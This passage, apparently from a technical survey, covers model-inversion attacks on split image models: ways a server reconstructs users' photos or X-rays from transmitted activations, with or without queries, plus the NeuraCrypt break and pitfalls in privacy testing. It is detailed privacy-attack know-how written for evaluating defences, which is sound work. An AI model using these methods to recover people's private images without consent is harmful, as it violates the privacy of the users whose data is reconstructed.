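Here δᵢ is the i-th noise pattern, σ sets its strength, and n is the number of patterns. Patterns that increase the mismatch get more weight in the sum, so the attacker moves the picture in the opposite direction. Yin and colleagues used 25 random patterns and their negatives, so n = 50.

This takes many queries, 50 for each picture at every training step. The CIFAR-10 experiment set aside 12% of 60,000 images to supply the activations, so a single pass through them takes 360,000 queries, and training normally takes many passes. The attacker can't make these queries in advance because each depends on the decoder's current output, so the client must keep responding throughout training.

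The noise was also faint, with σ = 0.001. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so an app that accepts only standard image files would round most of it away. An attacker could use stronger noise, which would make the estimate rougher, or bypass the file format on their own phone.

Ginver's reconstructions from activations after four layers had an SSIM above 0.8 on both CIFAR-10 and a set of face photographs, but those from after the last convolutional layer were unclear. With exact gradients, the same method reached a median SSIM of 0.703 on CIFAR-10 and 0.651 on faces from that last layer, so the loss at depth seems to come from the estimated gradients rather than from missing information in the activations. For most systems, collecting pairs from public images takes much less work. Ginver matters when the private data is so unusual that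 its owner relies on nobody else having similar data.

### Adding a generative image model

The inverse network blurs details that the activations don't determine, so several recent attacks add an image generator to fill in plausible ones. These attacks differ in the access they need, and their abstracts don't always make this clear.

FIA-Flow needs only input-activation pairs. Its first network translates the activations into the compressed code that Stable Diffusion uses for images. A second network, adapted from Stable Diffusion, adjusts that code to resemble the code of a real photograph, and a ready-made decoder turns it into a picture. When FIA-Flow was trained on 4,096 pairs from ResNet-50, a classifier correctly labelled 71.3% of the reconstructions for a cut after the first group of layers, 69.8% after the third, and 36.8% after the fourth and last.

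At that last cut, Ren and colleagues also tried the first network without the generator. PSNR was almost the same without it (20.36 dB) as with it (20.31 dB), but the classifier labelled only 4.4% of the resulting pictures correctly. A developer looking only at PSNR would have concluded that the generator made no difference.

Perera and colleagues study inversion mainly as a service, for example to let someone view the scene behind a camera's alert, but their method works equally well as an attack. They queried five recent image networks once, before training, and tested on 4,474 photographs of 512 by 512 pixels. Their method first predicts a range of image codes compatible with the activations, then draws one at random and refines it in steps, using the activations each time.

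A single step gives roughly the average of all compatible images, much as the plain inverse network does. On ConvNeXt, one of the five networks, PSNR fell from 21.87 dB with one step to 20.78 dB with twenty, so refinement made the images worse by this measure. LPIPS, which compares images by the responses of a trained network and follows human judgement more closely, improved from 0.421 to 0.171 (lower is closer). This trade-off is known to occur because a sharp guess that puts an edge in slightly the wrong place has a larger pixel error than a blur. The twenty-step images were also far more useful to a snooping server. CLIP gave 80.6% of them the same label as the original, compared with 45.1% for the first stage of FIA-Flow, which had the higher PSNR.

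Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, present progressive feature optimisation (PFO), an attack whose main results assume white-box access to the client half rather than query access. PFO uses a GAN, an image generator trained against a second network that tries to tell its pictures from real ones. It searches for the generator input whose picture produces the observed activations, then adjusts the generator's internal values block by block, from overall shape to fine detail. It needs white-box access because every adjustment uses gradients through the client half.

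The paper also includes a version for attackers who can only query the client. It replaces the gradients with a search that tries many candidates, keeps the best and focuses the next round near them. Each candidate requires a query, and the search starts over for every image. In the table below, the first two columns of scores are for PFO and the last is for a plain inverse network, a baseline from the same paper. All scores are PSNR in decibels, on small face photographs.

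| Cut | PFO with the weights | PFO with queries only | Inverse network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 33.10 | 19.26 | 25.13 |
| Middle | 27.43 | 17.50 | 22.95 |
| Deep | 21.80 | 14.32 | 20.76 |

The query-only version outperforms the only other GAN attack that Qiu and colleagues compare it with, which was adapted in the same way. But the inverse network, which also needs no weights, beats the query-only version by more than 5 dB at every cut. A developer who takes the middle column as the best an attacker can do with queries would badly underestimate the risk.

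### How the test goes wrong

A poor reconstruction may mean that the activations contain little information about the input, or that the tester's inverse network is bad. An inverse network that learns nothing outputs the average training image every time, so that image's score is a useful baseline. In Hoefler and colleagues' experiments on small natural images, the average image had an SSIM of 0.145. A score near this baseline means that the network recovered nothing about individual images, but it doesn't show which of the two causes is responsible.

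When trained on too few pairs, the inverse network reconstructs its training images well but new images badly. Adding pairs narrows the gap. This problem is easy to see if the tester records the reconstruction error on both training images and new ones.

Mismatched query data is harder to spot. Testers normally check the inverse network on query images they held back from training, and it may do well on those because they come from the same pool. The failure appears only on images like the users' own. A network trained on noise could reconstruct fresh noise tolerably and still fail on photographs, and one trained on studio portraits could do poorly on dim snapshots. Testers therefore have to compute the final score on realistic inputs that have passed through the app's cropping and resizing.

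If the network is too small or has trained too briefly, the error is high even on the training pairs, and it may still be falling when training stops. *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization* (2025) replaces the generator in an existing attack with a larger decoder and reports better reconstructions. The decoder has eight residual blocks and about 712,000 parameters, and trains for 50 passes through the data. Even this decoder is tiny by current standards, so limited computing power is a poor excuse for a weak test. A tester can check the decoder by moving the cut to just after the first layer and training the same decoder there. He and colleagues got nearly perfect images at that depth, so a decoder that can't do so probably has a bug.

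A decoder can also have the wrong structure for the activations. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and represent each as a list of numbers, called a token. Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi (2026), in *Position Matters*, attacked one with a standard convolutional decoder, which assumes that neighbouring tokens come from neighbouring patches. It reached an average SSIM of 0.700. When the client shuffled the tokens, the score fell to 0.246, and the system looked private. But each token still carried traces of its original position, and a second network could use these traces to put most of the tokens back in order. More pairs or longer training would not have revealed this, because the decoder was built for tokens in their original order.

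Hoefler and colleagues' convolutional decoder failed when the client sent activation values at random positions, so they tried two more decoders that ignore order. These did no better than the average image, which is much stronger evidence than the first decoder's failure that the values alone revealed little.

The test can also exaggerate the danger. If photographs of the same person appear in both the training pairs and the test images, the network may partly be reproducing a face it was trained on. Qiu and colleagues avoided this by keeping the people in the two sets separate. An image generator can also mislead by inventing detail. If the method samples at random, as that of Perera and colleagues does, the tester can partly check for this by reconstructing the same activations several times. Number plates or facial features that change between reconstructions are invented. Those that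 stay the same may be real, but the tester can confirm this only by comparing them with the original.

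## What can be determined about the client half without queries

A server that can't query the client has no input-activation pairs on which to train an inverse network. It still has the activations it receives, its own half of the model (f2), and sometimes the labels. Most query-free attackers also use auxiliary data, such as public chest X-rays if the clients are hospitals.

The server can use all this to check a guess that the client half is some function h. It can run h on its auxiliary data and compare the outputs with the activations it has received. If h is correct and the auxiliary data has the same distribution as the private data, the outputs and the activations will have the same averages, spreads and correlations. The server can also feed h's outputs into f2 and see whether the predictions match the labels of the auxiliary data, but an incorrect h can pass both checks.

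### An example with two numbers

Suppose each private input is a pair of numbers x = (a, b). The two are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The label depends only on b. The server knows all this, and it also knows that the client half is one of two functions, each equally likely:

f1(a, b) = (a, b)  or  f1(a, b) = (1 − a, b)

If a is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so is 1 − a. Both functions therefore produce activations spread evenly over a square. They also lead to the same predictions, because f2 uses only b. Collecting more activations therefore doesn't help tell the functions apart.

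Say the server receives the activations (0.2, 0.7). It knows that b is 0.7 and that a is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. The guess with the lowest expected squared error is halfway between, at 0.5, and this is true whatever activations arrive. The mean squared error of always guessing 0.5 is

∫₀¹ (a − 0.5)² da = 1/12 ≈ 0.083

Someone who had never seen the activations would do equally well. If the server instead picks one of the functions and trusts it, its error is zero when it picks correctly. When it picks the wrong one, it guesses 1 − a every time, and the error is

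∫₀¹ (a − (1 − a))² da = 1/3

Picking a function at random gives an average error of 1/6, twice the error of guessing 0.5. A tester who happened to pick the wrong function would see four times the error of guessing 0.5, and might wrongly conclude that *a* was well hidden.

A single query is enough to determine which function the client is using. If the attacker has the client half process an input with a = 0.2, the first activation is 0.2 for one function and 0.8 for the other. The server can then read a exactly from every user's activations, including those it stored before the query.

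The squared error also doesn't measure how much the server knew before the query. The server had narrowed a down to two values for each user and could tell which users had the same a. Because the same function applies to everyone, learning one user's a from any outside source would have revealed everyone else's, unless that a was exactly 0.5.

### When the server can work it out by watching

The two functions are indistinguishable only because a has a symmetric distribution. If larger values of a were more common, with probability density 2a, the first activation would average 2/3 under one function and 1/3 under the other. The average of 50 activations would typically be within about 0.03 of the correct value, so the server could tell the functions apart without a query.

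A correlation between a and b would also reveal which function the client uses. If a tends to be large when b is large, the first function's activations rise together, while the second's move in opposite directions. Photographs contain many such regularities. For example, skies tend to be at the top, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours.

Labels can also help. Suppose the label is 1 whenever a exceeds 0.7. Then f2 must output 1 when the first activation is above 0.7 if the client uses the first function, or below 0.3 if it uses the second. The server has f2, so it can check which is the case. This works only if replacing a with 1 − a can change the label. A label that is 1 when a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 would leave the server as uncertain as before.

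The skewed distribution settled the question only because the server had just two functions to consider. If the client half could be any continuous function, the server would also have to consider

f1(a, b) = (√(1 − a²), b)

When a has density 2a, √(1 − a²) has the same distribution as a, so the server again cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. The server can rule out some of these alternatives if it knows the architecture. For example, a single linear layer can compute 1 − a but not √(1 − a²).

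### The general result

Statisticians call an unknown function identifiable if the available data and assumptions determine it, apart from differences that don't matter. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) gives a formal definition for independent component analysis, the problem of recovering independent sources from mixtures, such as voices from recordings of a crowded room. The recordings determine the sources up to their order and scale if the mixing is linear and at most one source is normally distributed, but they generally don't if the mixing can be nonlinear.

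A measure-preserving automorphism is a function m that turns inputs into other inputs but leaves their overall distribution unchanged, as swapping a for 1 − a does in the example. Because f1(m(x)) then has the same distribution as f1(x), a server can't tell the two apart from any number of activations. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) notes that these functions give infinitely many solutions to the nonlinear problem. According to *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021), even knowing the exact distribution of the sources isn't enough to identify the right one. A server with unlimited auxiliary data, but no labels and no knowledge of what kind of function f1 is, would be unable to identify f1 for the same reason.

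Researchers have run into this problem when training networks to translate between two collections of images, such as photographs and paintings, without matched pairs. *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space* (2020) tested CycleGAN, a well-known method of this kind, with handwritten digits from MNIST as both collections, so the correct translation was to leave every image unchanged. CycleGAN could still learn a different mapping that preserved the distribution. For example, if all ten digits are equally common, a network can turn every 2 into a 7 and every 7 into a 2, and the collection as a whole looks the same.

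*Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier proofs that such wrong mappings exist for all continuous distributions under mild conditions. Labels can rule them out. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) describes a result by Shrestha and Fu that matching the distributions separately for each label identifies the mapping, and that as few as two labels can be enough. A split-learning server that has the labels could try this by comparing healthy scans with healthy scans and diseased with diseased. This works only if the labels carry the right information. In the example with two numbers, *a* has the same even distribution whatever the label, so matching label by label does not help.

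Shrestha and colleagues show that a single pair can be enough if, for every input number, there is a group of outputs that all depend on it and share no other input. This condition, with some technical assumptions, rules out every alternative except those that reorder the input numbers or transform each one separately. Matching the distributions leaves only a finite number of these, and a randomly chosen pair then eliminates all the wrong ones with probability 1. On images of 128 by 128 pixels, they report that up to ten pairs usually give sensible results.

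The proof assumes an invertible mapping, but a client half with ReLUs and pooling generally isn't invertible. Early convolutional layers do roughly meet the condition, because each pixel affects only nearby activations. For those layers at least, a server that learns the inputs behind a few stored activations might gain far more than those images.

### Hidden information and missing information

Suppose the client half in the example sent only b. The server's best guess for a would again be 0.5, with the same error of 1/12. Neither queries nor the client half's weights would help, because the activations would contain no information about a. A query-free test gives both systems the same score, even though the original one protects a only until somebody makes a query.

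Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, calculate how much protection comes from missing information alone. They assume an attacker who knows the encoder, which corresponds to the client half, and the distribution of the inputs, and they derive a lower bound on the attacker's mean squared error. When the encoder adds no noise, this bound is above zero only if changing the input in certain directions never affects the output. The bound is higher when the discarded information is hard to guess from the input distribution. Any further protection that a query-free test seems to show depends on the attacker not knowing the client half or on the test using a weak attack.

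### How cryptographers treat the same question

Cryptographers also classify attacks by what the attacker can see or choose, and their categories fairly closely match the levels of access to a split model.

| Attack on a cipher | What the attacker has | Closest case for a split model |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext-only | Encrypted messages | A server that only watches |
| Known-plaintext | Some messages and their encrypted versions | A server that later learns some of the inputs |
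| Chosen-plaintext | Encrypted versions of any messages it chooses | A server that can query the client |

In *NeuraCrypt is not private*, Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021) count an attack as ciphertext-only even if the attacker knows the distribution of the original messages. A server with auxiliary data but no pairs therefore still belongs in the first row.

Modern ciphers have to withstand chosen-plaintext attacks. In the standard test, the attacker picks two messages, receives the encryption of one, and has to say which it was. The attacker can request the encryption of any message during the test. The cipher passes if no feasible attacker does noticeably better than random guessing. A client half that adds no randomness fails, because the attacker can query it with both inputs and see which activations match.

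Designers expect ciphers to resist chosen-plaintext attacks even when such attacks seem unrealistic. Carlini and colleagues explain that this is because attacks improve, and cryptographers can often turn a chosen-plaintext attack into a known-plaintext attack and then into one that needs only ciphertexts.

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key. A leaked key is easier to replace than a leaked design. Publishing the design also lets outsiders look for flaws.

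The client half's weights could in principle serve as a key, but a good key is random, comes from a set too large to search, and belongs to one user or group. Training pushes the weights towards values useful for the task, and often every phone with the app has the same weights. In the example with two numbers, the key is a single bit shared by all users.

### NeuraCrypt: a random network as the key

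In June 2021 Adam Yala, Homa Esfahanizadeh and colleagues proposed *NeuraCrypt*, a system that used random weights as a key. It was meant to let hospitals publish data for training models without revealing the medical images behind it. Each hospital would pass its X-rays through a private neural network with random weights and publish the outputs, called encodings, along with the diagnoses. Anyone could then train a classifier on the encodings. This is much like a split model in which the client half is random and never trained, and the server has the labels.

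NeuraCrypt cuts an image into square patches and passes each through several random linear layers with ReLUs between them. It adds a random vector that depends on the patch's position, applies another ReLU and a final random linear layer, and then shuffles the patches. A hospital uses the same weights and position vectors for all its images but shuffles each image's patches differently.

The security argument started from an ideal encoder, which would secretly rearrange all possible images at random so that each one turned into another with the same label. An attacker who saw an encoding would learn only the label, just as the server in the example learned b but couldn't determine a. Carlini and colleagues agree that this ideal is extremely secure. Even an attacker who could request the encoding of every other image would have only an even chance of telling apart two images with the same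 label.

A random neural network is only a stand-in for this ideal. NeuraCrypt's designers said that their proof didn't cover the actual network, so they tested it with attacks and published two challenges inviting others to break it. In the matching challenge, the attacker gets a set of X-rays and their encodings in a different order, and has to match each X-ray to its encoding. In the encoder challenge, the attacker gets the encodings and some other X-rays, and has to work out the hospital's encoder.

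### The attack

Carlini and colleagues solved the matching challenge completely, without queries or known pairs. Because they knew NeuraCrypt's design, they could create as many random encoders as they liked, encode their own images, and use the results to train a pair of networks to predict whether a patch and an encoded patch belonged together. The networks used simple statistics of the numbers in each patch, such as their average and spread. Although they were not trained on the hospital's encoder, they were right up to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

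The attack compared a whole image with an encoding by finding the best pairing of their patches and adding up the scores. This was more than 95% accurate at telling whether an image and an encoding matched. But each image had only one correct encoding among 10,000 or more, so even a small error rate produced many false matches, and only about 2% of the resulting pairs were correct.

The researchers then used the position vectors to undo the shuffling of the patches. Encoded patches from the same position shared the same added vector, so they tended to resemble each other even when they came from different images. The researchers used this resemblance to put the patches of all the encodings into a common order, then worked out how that order corresponded to positions in the original images. They could now compare images and encodings more accurately, and about half of the pairs were correct.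 Repeating the process improved the matching further.

The researchers could also use these imperfect pairs to copy the hospital's encoder by gradient descent. Each image's encoding contains about half a million numbers, and the encoder has about 30 million weights, so roughly 60 correct pairs are enough to determine it. Training worked despite the incorrect pairs. The researchers then encoded every original X-ray with the copy and matched it to the closest published encoding, and every match was correct.

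The attack correctly paired all 14,643 images in the challenge for both 2-layer and 7-layer encoders, in under six hours on one machine. It also succeeded against 15 layers on 10,000 ordinary photographs, so making the network deeper did not add the security it was supposed to.

### The designers' reply

Carlini and colleagues printed a reply from NeuraCrypt's designers, who said that the main challenge remained unsolved. They argued that a real attacker would have the encodings and some public X-rays, as in the encoder challenge, and that an attacker who already had all the hospital's original images would have no reason to attack the encodings. The designers accepted that the current version was insecure in the matching challenge and blamed its use of ReLUs. They also objected to the term "ciphertext-only" for the encoder challenge, since the attacker knows the distributions of both the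 images and the encoders. They had already shown that this knowledge was enough to break linear encoders.

Carlini and colleagues answered that the matching challenge would have been impossible if the system had achieved the ideal in the NeuraCrypt paper. They also described an absurd encoder that publishes each image unencrypted, followed by a long string of random-looking numbers. An attacker couldn't predict those numbers for new images and so would fail the encoder challenge, even though every image was visible. NeuraCrypt's designers replied that recovering the original data would also count as solving the challenge. On that reading the counterexample fails, and Carlini and colleagues concede that a better scoring rule could fix the problem.

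They also proved that an encoder close to the ideal would need to know the labels' rule in advance. Given such an encoder, someone could encode one healthy and one diseased X-ray under many different keys. The encodings would look like those of many different patients, so they could serve as a training set. A classifier trained on them, combined with a majority vote over many encodings of each new image, would diagnose almost perfectly from two labelled examples. Anyone with such an encoder could therefore train a classifier without publishing data.

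NeuraCrypt's designers had a point about its intended use. Carlini and colleagues admit that their attack needs some original images and say that NeuraCrypt could "for now" be used safely where only encodings are released. They worry that a hospital couldn't take the encodings back if someone found a better attack ten years later. They also note that an attacker could obtain an original by having a scan at the hospital and asking for a copy. This would give the attacker a start, though they would still have to find the scan's encoding among thousands to have a matched pair.

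### What happened to random encoders afterwards

*Syfer* (Yala, Quach and colleagues, 2022), by much of the same group, measured how well random weights protect the images. It counted the guesses that an attacker with all the original X-rays needed to correctly match one original to its encoding. With 10,000 images, random guessing takes about 10,000 attempts. When all of Syfer's layers had random weights, the attacker needed only 1.7 on average. Adding layers trained to defeat matching raised this to about 8,500. Accuracy fell somewhat, with the area under the ROC curve (0.5 for a useless classifier, 1 for a perfect one) dropping from 0.84 to 0.78 on average across four diagnoses.

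Publishing the true diagnoses removed most of this protection, and the attacker needed only 36 to 80 guesses, depending on the disease. Knowing which of two classes an image belongs to should by itself only halve the number of candidates, so the labels must have helped the attacker in other ways, probably by showing how the encoder treated diseased and healthy scans. Yala and colleagues therefore scrambled the labels too, which raised the number of guesses back to between about 1,700 and 13,200.

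In *PEOPL*, Esfahanizadeh, Yala and colleagues (2023) tested the query-free case. Their attacker trained its own encoder until its encodings of public X-rays had nearly the same distribution as the hospital's encodings. They scaled the error so that always guessing the average encoding would score 1. When the hospital's secret encoder was a single linear layer, the attacker's error was 0.43, so it had learned something about that encoder. The error rose to 4.44 with seven layers, much worse than guessing the average.

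The second result doesn't show that the activations are insufficient to determine the encoder. The attacker's encodings also matched the hospital's distribution less closely with seven layers than with one, so the training may have failed to find a good match, and a better attack might succeed. When the researchers gave an attacker the original X-rays in no particular order, it paired 89% of them correctly and recovered a close copy of the seven-layer encoder. Esfahanizadeh and colleagues advise against using their scheme for real sensitive data.

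Others kept building on NeuraCrypt. *Color-NeuraCrypt* (2023) adapted it to colour images but acknowledged that the matching attack still worked and that a ciphertext-only attack might be possible. *Secure-by-Disguise* (Rojas, He and colleagues, 2026) uses NeuraCrypt as a baseline for hiding medical images from a cloud provider. It separates an attacker who has no pairs from one who has obtained a few through a leak, so readers can see which kind of access each privacy result assumes.

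The client half of a typical phone app is less secret than NeuraCrypt's encoder, whose random weights each hospital was meant to keep private. An ordinary client half also sends its activations in a fixed order, whereas NeuraCrypt shuffled its patches. NeuraCrypt's attackers had to start by simulating random encoders, but a server's operator may be able to start with a published model.

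## Testing a deployed model without queries: imitating the client half

NeuraCrypt's attackers simulated random encoders, but that won't imitate an ordinary client half, because its weights come from training. However, the same training fitted the server half to the client half's activations, and the server has full access to its own half.

He and colleagues used this in their 2019 query-free attack. The attacker trains a shadow model g to take the client half's place in front of f2, then inverts the users' activations as if g were the client half. The attack suits a finished model whose client half the operator can't install or query, such as the one in the shop chain's security cameras.

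### Training a shadow model through the server half

The attacker needs auxiliary data with labels. He and colleagues consider this realistic because public datasets exist for many tasks. The attacker feeds each picture xᵢ through g, passes the result to f2, and compares the prediction with the correct label yᵢ:

min over g of (1/m) Σᵢ CrossEntropy(f2(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

The cross-entropy for one picture is −log p, where p is the probability the joined model gives to the correct label. It is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. The attacker adjusts only g, because if f2 could change too, training could produce activations unrelated to the client's.

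The attacker then runs the white-box search on a user's activations z, with g in place of f1. The attacker trains g once and repeats only the search for each image. Training g doesn't require users' activations, so the operator can prepare the attack before the first user arrives.

The server also has to hold the last layers of the model, because the loss depends on the final prediction. In a U-shaped split, the client keeps those layers. A third party can also hold them. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) proposes an auditing scheme for uses such as detecting card fraud. A data company runs the first layers of its model in secure hardware, an outside coordinator runs the rest of that model, and a bank's own model makes the final prediction. To train g this way, the coordinator would also have to imitate the bank's model.

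### What a low loss leaves open

A low loss means that f2 classifies g's outputs correctly, but the search also needs g's activations to match the client's, because it compares g(x) with z number by number. If g produces different activations that lead to the same labels, the search looks for the wrong picture.

Many such differences are possible. In the CIFAR-10 network, a pooling layer follows the fourth convolution and its ReLU. If pooling keeps the largest of every four numbers, the other three have no effect on the prediction, and neither does the position of the largest. The shadow model can get those three numbers and the position wrong without raising the loss. But the search optimizes for a match on every number, including the ones that don't affect f2's output.

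In the extreme case, g could classify the image by itself and output one fixed set of activations for each class. The loss would be low, but g(x) would contain nothing about the image except its class. A single convolutional layer can't do this, because each of its outputs depends on only a small patch of the image. As the client half gets deeper, g has more freedom and f2 has fewer layers to constrain it. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) mentions the same problem in attacks on models still in training, where an imitation can learn internal features that don't match the client's.

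Low accuracy through f2 is also hard to interpret. Hoefler and colleagues kept the server half frozen while they changed what the client sent, and could still recover images in cases where the server half classified badly. They point out that low accuracy shows only that the unmodified server no longer uses the information.

### Results under four conditions

He and colleagues varied what the attacker knew. The auxiliary data was either the model's own training set or different images from the same distribution, and the shadow model had either the client half's architecture or another one. The table gives SSIM, with PSNR in decibels in brackets.

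| Data | Architecture | MNIST, 1st conv. layer | MNIST, 2nd conv. layer and ReLU | CIFAR-10, 1st conv. layer | CIFAR-10, 4th conv. layer and ReLU | CIFAR-10, 6th conv. layer and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0.742 (17.60) | 0.498 (9.61) | 0.910 (21.16) | 0.175 (12.74) | 0.042 (11.09) |
| Different | Same | 0.912 (21.53) | 0.465 (9.27) | 0.915 (21.45) | 0.172 (11.51) | 0.010 (11.98) |
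| Same | Different | 0.643 (12.59) | 0.379 (8.05) | 0.634 (17.55) | 0.271 (12.46) | 0.025 (10.68) |
| Different | Different | 0.695 (17.86) | 0.323 (8.03) | 0.155 (13.06) | 0.047 (11.30) | 0.079 (11.47) |

On CIFAR-10, the attacker recovered recognisable images only when the network was split after the first layer and the attacker had the training set or knew the architecture. With neither, SSIM fell to 0.155, about half the 0.3 threshold for a recognisable image. When the split came after four or six layers, SSIM was below the threshold in every condition, and most PSNR scores were lower than a blank grey rectangle would get (about 12 dB).

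The MNIST SSIM scores are all above 0.3, but those after the second layer are hard to interpret. An all-black picture would score about 9.5 dB on MNIST, roughly the same as the best result in that column. SSIM is also at its maximum wherever both pictures are black, and most of a handwritten digit's picture is black. He and colleagues count these reconstructions as successful, and the printed examples may well be legible. But a tester who got an SSIM of 0.323 would need to compare it with the score of an all-black picture before drawing the same conclusion.

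Having the exact training set made little consistent difference, whereas a different architecture usually made the results worse. The individual numbers seem noisy, though. After the first MNIST layer, the attacker with different data did much better than the one with the real training set (0.912 versus 0.742), and after the fourth CIFAR-10 layer, the attacker with the wrong architecture did better than the one with the right architecture. Less knowledge seems unlikely to help, so these gaps probably reflect chance in training the shadow models. A tester should therefore train several shadow models from different random starting weights and report the spread.

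The "different" conditions are also fairly mild. The different data still came from MNIST or CIFAR-10, and the different architectures were similar to the real one. For the first CIFAR-10 cut, the shadow model had an extra layer of 16 filters in front of a layer of 64 filters like the client's. An operator who had only similar photographs and didn't know the architecture would probably get worse results than those in the bottom row.

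The 2019 conference paper is the better source to quote for these results, because the later journal version appears to mix two rows of the conference table. In the journal version, He and colleagues report PSNRs of 17.86 and 8.03 dB for the two MNIST cuts, alongside SSIMs of 0.64 and 0.38. In the conference table, those PSNRs are for the attacker with different data and a different architecture, while the SSIMs are for the attacker with the same data and a different architecture.

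### UnSplit: guessing the input and the weights together

UnSplit, the attack by Erdoğan and colleagues, needs only the activations and the architecture of the client half, and no auxiliary data, labels or access to the server half. They designed it for split learning, but the reconstruction does not use gradients. They also tested it on a client half that had trained for 20 passes through the data, so the results are relevant to finished models.

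The attacker creates a copy of the client half, f̃, with random weights θ̃, and a guessed image x̃. It then alternates between two searches:

x̃ ← argmin over x̃ of MSE(f̃(θ̃, x̃), z) + λ TV(x̃)

θ̃ ← argmin over θ̃ of MSE(f̃(θ̃, x̃), z)

In the first search, the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to bring its activations closer to z, and in the second, keeps the image fixed and changes the weights. The attacker repeats both until the results stop improving. Erdoğan and colleagues also tried updating the image and the weights in a single step, but this often worked badly. The attack took one to five minutes per image on a personal computer.

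Many combinations of image and weights fit the same activations. Suppose the first layer computes Wx + b. Halving every pixel and doubling W gives exactly the same output. A photographic negative also works, apart from effects at the picture's edges, because

(−W)(1 − x) + (b + W1) = Wx + b

where 1 is an all-white image. The later layers don't have to change at all, so these alternatives exist at any depth. Even with known weights, matching activations generally leaves a class of possible inputs, as *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) explains, and with unknown weights the class is larger. The smoothness penalty even favours faded pictures, since halving the contrast halves the total variation.

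The next table gives UnSplit's mean squared error for each depth of cut, and the accuracy of the cloned client half on test images.

| Layers on the client | MNIST error | MNIST clone | Fashion-MNIST error | Fashion-MNIST clone | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 | 97.45% | 0.084 | 86.11% | 0.051 | 58.03% |
| 2 | 0.076 | 95.69% | 0.197 | 84.34% | 0.065 | 54.02% |
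| 3 | 0.065 | 93.75% | 0.177 | 81.24% | 0.084 | 55.15% |
| 4 | 0.124 | 76.27% | 0.119 | 66.17% | 0.096 | 43.69% |
| 5 | 0.095 | 65.27% | 0.167 | 11.54% | 0.111 | 46.75% |
| 6 | 0.098 | 63.3% | 0.152 | 16.12% | 0.089 | 18.54% |
| Original model | | 98% | | 88% | | 71% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, filling the picture with the best single shade would give an error of about 0.095 on MNIST, 0.125 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.063 on CIFAR-10. UnSplit's error is clearly lower than this for the first three cuts on MNIST, but only for the first cut on the other two datasets. At the remaining cuts, most of its errors are no lower than the single-shade error.

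These errors may understate how much the pictures reveal, because a faded image or a negative has a large error even if a person can recognise it. Erdoğan and colleagues judge from the pictures that even an untrained client half can "leak considerable information". For this kind of attack, a tester should therefore correct the brightness and contrast of each reconstruction, try its negative, and then measure whether a person or a classifier can recognise it.

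The clones' results confirm that classification accuracy is a poor guide to inversion quality. With two layers on the client, the Fashion-MNIST clone reached 84.34% accuracy, close to the original's 88%, and the reconstruction error was 0.197. With five layers, the clone's accuracy was 11.54%, barely better than chance, yet the error was lower, at 0.167. A tester who saw only the accuracies would have expected the opposite. The five-layer clone was not necessarily better for inversion, though, because the attack used a stronger smoothness penalty for the deeper cuts and each figure comes from only 50 images.

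Erdoğan and colleagues also compared UnSplit with the shadow-model attack and got more accurate images from UnSplit. To give every attacker the same knowledge, they assumed that none had a dataset, which deprived the shadow-model attack of the labelled data it relies on entirely. The comparison supports using UnSplit when an operator has nothing resembling the users' data, but it doesn't show that UnSplit is stronger in general.

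With suitable data, the 2019 attack does much better than UnSplit at shallow cuts. On CIFAR-10, with the architecture known and the cut after one layer, it scored about 21 dB and UnSplit about 13 dB. On MNIST, with the cut after two layers, UnSplit scored higher, at about 11 dB compared with 9 or 10 dB. The two papers used different networks and images, so these comparisons are rough. A tester can run both attacks, since a server's operator who knows the architecture can get everything else the attacks require without much difficulty.

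### What has improved since

Attacks on finished image models have improved a great deal, but mostly for attackers with more access. The survey by Zhou and colleagues lists nine attacks on split systems, four of which target finished models. The first is the 2019 set of attacks by He and colleagues. The second, divide-and-conquer inversion, inverts the client half a few layers at a time and needs the client model, including statistics stored in its normalisation layers. The third, Ginver, needs the client's weights or queries to the client. The fourth, GLASS, searches an image generator for a picture with matching activations. Qiu and colleagues ran GLASS with the client's weights. When they ran it without the weights, they used queries.

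The newest attacks follow the same pattern. PFO needs the weights or queries, while FIA-Flow (Ren and colleagues) and the method of Perera and colleagues need input-activation pairs. Their results don't measure how well a server would do without queries.

*Membership inference attacks against split inference* (2026) reports an attack that works even under worst-case query-free conditions. The attack tries to determine whether a record was in the model's training data, which is a different harm from reconstructing a user's photograph, so a developer who tests only for inversion would miss it.

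Improvements in white-box inversion could help a query-free attacker, because the second step of the 2019 attack is a white-box search through the shadow model g. On small face photographs, Qiu and colleagues' PFO beat the 2019 search by 6 to 9 dB at three cuts when both had the client's real weights. An attacker could run PFO through g instead, but this would help only if g were already a good imitation of the client. If g were a poor imitation, the 2019 search would produce an obvious blur, but PFO's generator might produce a sharp, convincing face that belonged to nobody, which would make the failure harder to spot.

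Better imitation of the client half is the more important improvement still needed, and most progress on it comes from attacks on models in training. Some of these attacks train the shadow model to produce outputs that resemble the activations the server has received, which the 2019 loss does not use. Zhu and colleagues report that their attack of this kind works at a deep CIFAR-10 cut where earlier passive attacks recovered nothing useful. The server of a deployed model also receives activations, so a tester can add a similar term to the 2019 loss.

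If the client half is a public image encoder that the developer has trained further, a tester should also try loading the public weights into g and adjusting them through f2. The public weights are a starting point much closer to the real client half than random weights are.

### Telling a failed imitation from a protected input

When a query-free test produces poor images, either the shadow model is wrong or the activations contain too little information. A server can't easily tell which, but a developer can, because the developer has the real client half.

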